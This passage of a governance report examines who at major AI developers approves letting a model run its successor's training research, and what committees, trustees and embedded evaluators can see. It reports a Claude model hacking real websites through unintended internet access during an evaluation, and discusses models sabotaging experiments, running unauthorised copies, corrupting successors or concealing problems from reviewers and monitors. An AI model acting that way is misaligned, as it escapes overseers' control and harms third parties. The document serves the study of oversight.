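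If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them. For example, the board might favour the project by five to two, with two of the Trust's four directors in the majority. If the trustees replaced both with opponents, the board would oppose the project by four to three. If they removed both without replacing them, the remaining directors would still favour it by three to two. If one of the two held the designated seat, and the nominating committee and the employees rejected the change, the trustees could replace only the other, and the board would still favour the project by four to three.

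Casting one share's vote might take a day, but finding two people willing to join a listed company's board in order to overrule its chief executive would take much longer. The seat that Kreps gave up in May was still empty more than five months later, even though no crisis was making recruitment harder. New directors would also have to learn enough about the project to defend their votes. Anthropic's waiting period after training lasts 14 days, so the model would very likely have been running experiments for months before the new board could stop it.

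The threat of replacement could work sooner, because directors who expect the trustees to hold them responsible may ask harder questions at the start. But the threat would have to be credible, and a Trust that has gone months without filling the board majority it can appoint does not look ready to carry it out.

The Trust is better suited to changing the rules before a project comes up. A board with four Trust directors could, in a single vote, require management to get its approval before any model directs a large share of the training experiments for its successor. When the trustees fill the empty seat, they could look for candidates who favour such a rule, but they could not bind the new director to vote for it. Under the rule, such a project would have to wait until the board decided, however long that took.

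## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no body comparable to Anthropic's trust, whose trustees can at least choose directors who favour a stricter rule. The four companies' published rules leave approval of automated AI research to managers, and two of the four do not make clear which managers.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes two bodies that might have a say over automated research. The lab's Launch Review forum can refuse approval, but it deals with model releases. The AGI Futures Council only makes recommendations. It advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Its members come from Google's senior management and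 from the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Most of Alphabet's directors are not executives, so the council may well include people from outside management.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the rule closest to the test case. Once a model reaches certain levels of skill at AI research or at evading human oversight, "high-risk internal deployments" may begin only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. Putting a model in charge of its successor's training experiments ought to count as high-risk. Google DeepMind does not identify the function, which could be the Launch Review forum, another committee or a single executive.

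The lab might also not realise in time that it needed this approval. It commits to fully assessing a new model's abilities before the first external release, but the test case involves no release. It also checks models at other stages "as appropriate", and it can treat a speed-up in its own research as evidence, so it would probably notice, though no fixed step guarantees that it would.

Later in 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and reports to Pichai. He oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. If the unnamed function also answers to him, the people who decide whether a model may help build the next one report to the person responsible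 for delivering it. They would understand the experiments well but would not be independent. Google described its forum and council before this change and may have altered them since.

It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Another outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's new governance section "thin"; the section has three sentences and names nobody.

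In 2019 Google announced a council of outsiders to consider hard cases such as facial recognition, but it soon ended the council and wrote that it was "going back to the drawing board" (*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

### Microsoft

Microsoft builds its own models as well as selling access to OpenAI's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's compliance document. Under Microsoft's framework, the "Executive Officers" in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to deploy a model. The board of directors and the internal auditors oversee the process but have no part in individual decisions. The framework does not mention the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI in 2022.

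The executives should be reasonably well informed. They receive test results from before and after staff add safeguards, and a recommendation that must show why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so the people who want to go ahead do not control all the evidence.

On paper, Microsoft's rules for automated research are strict. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. It reaches High if it can do several days' worth of general work on its own, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. In either case, Microsoft must add safeguards and test again until the model rates Low or Medium. A Medium model can handle a few hours of software work but needs people to correct complex errors. Taken literally,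 the rule would forbid the test case, because a model that needed that much help could not run a research programme. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk it finds.

However, the executives who would approve the project also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They might rate a very capable model as medium risk because it is closely monitored, even though monitoring does not make it less capable. It is also unclear whether the rule covers models used only inside the company. Microsoft writes about deployment mostly in terms of customers, and its wider governance has the same emphasis. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process "before release", and the 2026 edition has a section on decisions to make AI technologies available. A manager could argue that a model used only by Microsoft's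 researchers has not been released or made available.

### Meta

Meta is the clearest of the four about who decides. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version took effect in April 2026, gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. One passage allows either of them to approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference hardly matters, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. They also confirm changes to the framework.

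Neither is independent of the research. Meta created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired to lead its new superintelligence lab. Unless Meta has since separated the two jobs, the person in charge of building the models also approves them. The director would know enough to object but could not overrule a superior. Meta's board oversees general compliance, and an internal governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk, but neither has to approve a model.

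Meta's rules cover the test case better than the others'. Meta counts making a model available only to its own staff as deployment, although not every requirement applies to every form of deployment. One danger it plans for is that AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. It therefore tests whether a model can do the work of a senior research engineer, and whether AI progress is substantially faster than in the past.

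Meta proposes to measure that acceleration by how soon a model reaches the ceiling of new public benchmarks. A model would have to do so within six months on at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields. Outsiders could check this, unlike the forecast behind Anthropic's November finding. The measure is imperfect, because industry-wide progress unrelated to automation at Meta might also let models master benchmarks quickly.

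In April, Meta changed its response to a Critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", so work can now continue if the Chief AI Officer and the director find the risk acceptable. Meta regularly assesses the risks of using models internally and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate". Its staff might warn the authorities sooner, but the Future of Life Institute thought Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

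### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. Black (2026), in *Musk’s AI Startup Is a Payload SpaceX Can’t Afford*, described how Musk put it under his rocket company, SpaceX, early in the year. It is now a subsidiary called SpaceXAI, according to Banks (2026), though it still used its old name when it issued its current safety policy on 30 June.

xAI promises in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) to develop, release or use a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it does not identify any person, committee or board that determines this. It assigns unnamed "risk owners" to reduce risks and watch for serious incidents, and the framework's governance section consists of two sentences about following the law and the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the approver is independent, knows enough or could refuse Musk.

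The promise covers development and use as well as release, so it is broad enough to include the test case. But xAI has no threshold for automated AI research. The nearest category is loss of control, and xAI calls the exact scenarios "speculative". Nothing in the text requires a team to ask anyone before having a model run its experiments.

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and criticized its August 2025 policy for having no procedure that connected its thresholds to deployment decisions. The newer June policy partly addresses this by requiring a decision on risk before a public release, but it doesn't specify who decides. It is also hard to see how xAI applies the policy. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that the company released a new model in July without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish their safety tests.

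In practice, the decision presumably belongs to Musk or someone he trusts. Banks writes that xAI lost its founders in March, which must mean Musk's co-founders. Probably no one left at xAI could refuse Musk the way an Anthropic co-founder might refuse Amodei.

### A board of shareholders' representatives, or a separate body

Executives make the first decision at OpenAI and Anthropic too, but OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust oversee them. The chief executive cannot abolish either body just by reorganising the company.

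At Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, management sets up the safety reviews and can change them. Management answers to an ordinary corporate board elected by shareholders, and founders often control the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half of Alphabet's. Directors can raise safety concerns, but unlike the members of OpenAI's safety committee, they don't have to put safety ahead of shareholders.

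This difference may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's committee may not hear about an internal project, and Anthropic's trustees might need months to stop one. The institute's reviewers graded governance and accountability at B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI, and did not assess Microsoft. OpenAI has a separate nonprofit but scored only slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The grades also cover whistleblowing and use evidence only up to 3 June, so they are only a rough guide to how much the structure helps.

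There are good reasons to leave the decision to executives. If Meta's Chief AI Officer approves a project that goes wrong, it is clear who was responsible. At OpenAI, where the decision passes through staff, an advisory group, the chief executive and a committee, each can say that another had the final word. Executives can also act faster than a committee of part-time outsiders.

The other argument is that a large parent company has more to lose. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and Microsoft from software and cloud services, and a disaster caused by an experimental model could damage those businesses. A start-up whose whole value depends on its next model has more reason to take risks. SpaceX shows how this might work. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) reported that the company's filing before its stock market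 listing disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks from Grok. Several AI safety groups also sent a letter about xAI to SpaceX's prospective investors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser whose organisation helped write the letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among leading developers, and that this exposed SpaceX to greater regulatory risk.

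This argument works best for harms that cost the company money, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth and the public would bear the rest. It is also weaker for research inside the company, which customers and investors do not see until something escapes. A rich parent gives managers a reason to be careful, but it does not give anyone the right to refuse them. SpaceX had a lot to lose, yet it listed its shares in the same month that its subsidiary published a safety policy with no named decision-maker.

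### What "the developer" would mean

Suppose a law allowed a model to direct the training of its successor only if "the developer" approved. At Meta, the approval might be the signature of the officer who runs the lab. At Microsoft, it could come from an executive's delegate, and the framework does not bar that delegate from having a stake in the project. xAI could count almost anyone's agreement. Any of these would satisfy the law as well as the consent of OpenAI's safety committee, so a company in a hurry would have no reason to set up a stronger body, and a company that already had one would have a reason to bypass it.

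Lawmakers could define the approver more tightly. If the law required developers to publish which office decides, Google DeepMind and xAI would have to change their policies, while Meta would already comply. If it also barred anyone responsible for delivering the next model from approving projects, Meta would probably need a new approver, and so would Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives sign off on their own companies' projects. If it required an approver whom the chief executive could not dismiss, none of the four companies in this section would comply. OpenAI could turn to its safety committee and Anthropic to its board or the Trust, but both companies would first have to make such projects wait for that body's consent.

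## What the committees and trustees get to see

Requiring a committee to approve every automated AI research project would achieve little if the committee could not tell a safe project from a dangerous one. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have other jobs, while the AI agents whose work they would judge run experiments day and night. Part-time overseers could still set the conditions for a research programme or refuse to let it start. To do that well, they need prompt information that does not come only from the people asking for permission, and the public evidence suggests they get little of it.

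### Meetings, briefings and staff

Neither company appears to publish how often its overseers meet. OpenAI (2025) still described its committee's work as oversight of major releases. Management is to brief the committee on those releases late in a model's development, and the briefings need not cover research inside the company. There is no public sign that the committee has its own staff, budget or advisers.

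Anthropic's trustees have a firmer right to information, because Anthropic must brief them regularly, though its policy sets no interval. They also receive the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals.

The trustees presumably see more than the public does. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below double and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

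Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the August report at 186 pages, and the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees no staff to help them read it. Unless the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October provides money for advisers, the trustees would depend on the company's goodwill for it. When the August report came out, the trustees had not used their right to request an external review. Mowshowitz would have requested one for the next report at the latest.

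### What happens between two reports

The report Anthropic published on 14 August described the company as of 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. That is about eight times as long as the 14 days Anthropic now waits before using a new model for research. Four days after the review appeared, Anthropic was already writing about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

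Models can change a great deal in six months, the longest gap that Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. An overseer could therefore be relying on a description of a model that succeeded at about a quarter of such tasks while the company was using one that succeeded at about three quarters.

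The number of experiments is an even bigger problem. In April, Anthropic's agents spent 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing on one open problem in AI safety. Suppose a company runs 100 agents around the clock on projects of that size. They would finish three projects a day, which makes 273 in a three-month gap between reports and 546 in a six-month gap. If the trustees held a two-hour briefing every three months and discussed nothing else, they would have about 26 seconds for each project. The computing for those three months would cost about $5 million, probably too little to catch a board's attention.

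Real projects vary in size, and a shortage of computing power would slow large training experiments much more than small ones. But 100 agents is few compared with the 30,000 working on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, even if many of those were not doing research.

Full-time staff could not review every experiment either. At August's rate, Anthropic's monitors would flag 1.3 million transcripts in three months, and people would read about 650 of them.

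A committee could decide in advance how many agents may run, which systems they may change, which monitors must be working and what result would stop the programme. It could also require management to return for another review whenever the number of agents or the computing budget doubled, so that reviews became more frequent as research sped up.

### Evidence from the company

Overseers who set limits also have to find out whether the company keeps to them, and most of the evidence comes from the company.

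Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A trustee who relied on the report alone would have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence.

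METR could ask for more than the report contained. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Trustees could ask as many questions, but they would need to know which ones to ask.

Committees and trustees cannot learn of a problem by questioning the company if the company is unaware of it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting also switched off logging, and the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its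 assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist.

Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Claude had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It deserves credit for disclosing both failures, but its managers could not have briefed the trustees on them while they were happening. To find them at the time, someone would have had to check the systems directly.

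The company's tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer show gains. The company therefore has to rely more on surveys and expert judgement, the kind of evidence that METR found weak in February.

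### Evidence from the models

Anthropic also used a model to check whether the missing filters had done any harm. Claude Sonnet 5 screened everything people had typed in about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

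No team of people could have read 133 million exchanges, so the method was sensible. But Anthropic's conclusion that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk depends partly on Sonnet 5 having flagged the transcripts that mattered. Staff who read only flagged transcripts cannot discover what the model missed. The danger would be greater with automated research, where one Claude model might be used to check whether another had sabotaged an experiment. If the two shared a flaw from their training, the second might overlook what the first had done.

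For the August report, Anthropic also gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. It also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but published the report without addressing them in the detail it thought they deserved.

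This kind of review could help trustees because it is quick and cheap, and it revealed a disagreement among executives. Its criticisms are useful because people can check them. A favourable review would be worth much less, because a model that was concealing problems would also write one.

Anthropic's policy warns that much of the key evidence may be suspect once models pass the threshold for automated research. The policy calls for careful analysis, but this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic has not committed to following unilaterally.

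An approver could make the advice a condition of approval, requiring the company to keep logs where the models cannot alter them, have people read a random sample of all transcripts as well as the flagged ones, and use another developer's model for part of the screening. These checks would cost little compared with the research itself.

### Staff who go round management

Employees may notice a problem before it appears in a written report. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone raising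 safety concerns. These promises add to any legal protections for whistleblowers. In March 2026 the company also published a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must be told promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The trustees receive neither, so they depend on the directors to tell them. The rule about complaints against the officer does not specify which director receives them, and two of the directors are Dario and Daniela Amodei. The policy also has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

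The channel covers breaches of the policy, so in the test case an engineer who thought the project reckless might have no breach to report if the officer had approved it properly. The engineer could still comment on the next Risk Report. Anthropic shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and staff comments on the draft go to the board and the trustees. These comments could be the trustees' best source of dissent, but they arrive only as often as the reports do.

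### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or corrupt its successor, long before release. Pre-release tests could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, which began earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outsiders employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

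Anthropic began with a team of six from METR, which had already reviewed several of its Risk Reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and a workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

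OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Company | Scope | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
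| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then probably a test of its monitoring | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors; six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings public |
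| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks | Possible redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, confirms that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

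The restrictions on conversations may matter more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training and in-house use, the stages that automated research involves. But according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule helps prevent gossip from being published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether a worried researcher's concerns become public. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

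OpenAI's arrangement gives overseers a clear advantage, because Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house. If Transluce found that this model deceived its testers, it could not publish the result, but the committee would presumably learn of it. The committee would then have to decide what to do without the help of public pressure on management.

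METR has closer access at Anthropic, but its findings are less certain to reach the trustees. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which ones depended on the missing evidence, but it wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Trustees would want to see the evidence in full, because their own judgement would matter where results are ambiguous. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the embedded evaluators, does not require METR or Anthropic to show them this evidence. The trustees could get round this by requesting a private external review of the next Risk Report.

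The arrangements are new and may improve. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Committees and trustees could give the findings that influence by refusing to consider a project until an assessor had reported on it.

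### Expertise and independence

Two of the five known members of OpenAI's committee, Kolter and Christiano, have done research on AI safety. None of Anthropic's four trustees has made a career in the field, and neither member of its board's safety and risk committee has a background in AI research.

Generalists can catch some errors. An economist such as Ben Bernanke would not need to understand AI to object to a small survey with badly framed questions. The trustees would be less likely to notice that the February report had ignored research speedups short of full automation, because that requires knowing how AI development works. No member of either body could have found the missing filters by reading documents, because finding them required access to the systems.

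EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, on the evaluators at Anthropic. She says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Independence matters more than expertise for the person who makes the final decision. A trustee can hire an expert to explain an experiment, but expert advice doesn't remove the financial incentive that an executive with shares has to approve it. Independence matters more only if the trustees can choose their own experts and have time to listen to them before work begins. It also helps if at least one member can tell when an expert's answer is evasive. Few people can do this, and many of them have worked for a developer, as Christiano did.

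OpenAI's committee can ask Christiano whether a test for deception measures what management believes it measures. Anthropic's trustees would have to ask the company, or commission a review and wait for the answer.

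## Commercial pressure on the decision

A well-informed approver must also be willing to refuse, and refusing to let a model run its developer's research could cost the company a great deal of money. Anthropic's trustees own no shares and would lose none of that money themselves. They would still have to consider how a refusal might affect the company, its staff and its competitive position, and most of what they heard about this would come from people who stood to gain from the project.

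### What a refusal would cost

In the prospectus for its November 2026 listing, Anthropic put automated research, which Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop", at the core of its business plan and said it expected to lose to its rivals without automation. Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

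*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days later it told investors that it had met the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates more of the November text, in which Anthropic admits that it once failed to notice promptly how much its research had sped up, and that this could happen again. It does not intend to let Claude design frontier models on its own without effective human oversight. It is considering a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of the models' development, which would require it to decide who those people are.

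Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised more than $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, 19 November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. According to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

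Investors were paying for growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. At that rate it would take in about $68 billion a year, so the offer price valued the company at about 22 times annual sales.

Anthropic has also committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Nearly all of it is for computing, and Rijo puts the period covered at about two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, the commitment would come to about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of annual sales at the third-quarter rate.

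Anthropic's sales grew 47% between the second and third quarters. The same growth rate would bring fourth-quarter sales to about $25 billion. If the trustees somehow blocked an automated research project and sales stayed flat for a quarter as a result, Anthropic would forgo about $8 billion in that quarter alone. This is an extreme case, because the existing models would keep selling and human researchers would keep improving them.

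If a refused project left computers idle, Anthropic could also recover part of the cost by using them to serve customers and renting fewer. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. This was a main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. By Mowshowitz's count, it also had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could afford a refusal that lasted weeks or months. A refusal that lasted years would be much harder to afford, because even with all the proceeds of the listing, its cash would cover less than a quarter of its infrastructure commitments.

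Even without a vote, investors could put pressure on the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, as well as its decisions, by offering less for the company's shares. In June, when OpenAI was expected to go public, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said its structure might make it hard to do so at a reasonable valuation. He would not be surprised if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreements (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Those agreements stop OpenAI's directors from simply taking back the committee's power to halt a release.

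### Who gains if the work goes ahead

Dario Amodei, who approves Anthropic's Risk Reports, has a large financial stake in the company as one of its founders. In February each founder's holding was worth about $7 billion, or slightly less than 2% of the company, according to figures cited in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Later share sales will have reduced those percentages. A founder who still held 1.5% would have had shares worth $22.5 billion at the offer price, and would lose about $2.3 billion if the shares fell 10% from that price.

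ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so only about $450 million of that loss would be money the founder meant to keep. The promise makes greed a weaker motive, but a founder may want a high share price just as much in order to give more to charitable causes.

Employees paid in shares have the same kind of interest on a smaller scale. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls such employees "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. This claim is too sweeping for companies whose researchers have resigned over safety, but researchers who resign can no longer argue for safety inside the company.

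Google gains both as an Anthropic shareholder and as a supplier, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on its cloud services. Google DeepMind also competes with Anthropic. Google's shares generally carry no vote, so it cannot approve or forbid a project. But Anthropic would presumably owe its suppliers the money whether or not the trustees let a model use the computers, which gives managers a strong reason to keep them in use.

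The conflict is most awkward at the OpenAI Foundation because its wealth is largely its 26% stake in OpenAI, and its safety committee is supposed to be able to refuse approval. If a refusal lowered OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have given away. Fried and Reiter point out that the Foundation's directors decide which causes receive its money, so they would have less influence if it had less to give. They think this could make the directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

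The committee's members must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety matters. But the Foundation is a shareholder, and its grants, like OpenAI's mission, are meant to benefit humanity. A director could sincerely conclude that billions of dollars for medical research outweighed a small risk from an experiment, and the rule might not prevent that reasoning.

Anthropic's Trust has no such fortune to protect, because its share pays nothing. Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives it only a modest sum to cover its expenses. But Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit fund. A trustee who ran a charity would have a conflict of interest if the charity sought a grant from that fund or from a founder.

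### Pressure on people who own nothing

A company can deal with personal stakes by barring approvers from owning shares and making them withdraw from decisions that affect their other interests, but these rules do little about pressure on the institution. In November 2023, investors had no power to remove the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. But nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the directors with almost nobody to carry out the mission. Fried and Reiter add that engineers can take an abandoned project to another company or start their own.

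Commercial arguments also become harder to resist when someone presents them as safety arguments. Trustees who care only about humanity might approve a risky project because they believe a refusal would hand the lead to a less careful developer. Trustees who own no shares can still hold this belief, and an idealist may feel its force more than an investor would. When Anthropic published figures on AI's share of its research, its oversight of agents and its use of computing, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace. It did not specify how they would shift, but the statement hints that rivalry already shapes its choices.

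Anthropic's structure shields management from one source of pressure. The founders hold a bare majority of the general vote, so outside shareholders cannot replace the directors elected by that vote if those directors put safety ahead of profit. The duties of a public benefit corporation also help. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him, a situation that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid.

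Founder control would help Amodei refuse a profitable project, but it wouldn't help trustees refuse one he supported. Even without control, shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock.

Commercial pressure can also favor safety. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in revenue in the year to September, and companies that spend that much have good reason to leave a supplier that loses control of its models. This gives managers a motive to prevent accidents, but less reason to refuse an experiment that has not yet gone wrong, because customers see the products and not the research.

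Anthropic's share price rose about 7% when it announced a six-week training delay, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution. They may have approved of the extra security work, or they may have concluded that a model worth protecting for six weeks must be very valuable. In either case, the trustees could not infer from the rise what would happen if they blocked a project for a year. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" would come if the public benefit became costly.

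### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter think it can be dangerous to give people like the trustees too much power. They studied companies in which "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors, can override investors to serve a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. They found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. They settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities,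 and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

The board had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman returned, most of the directors left and several safety-minded researchers later departed. They therefore regard Anthropic's "kill switch", which let a supermajority of stockholders end the Trust, as an advantage. They expect trustees who know that investors can dismiss them to avoid extreme decisions, and investors to be more willing to fund the company.

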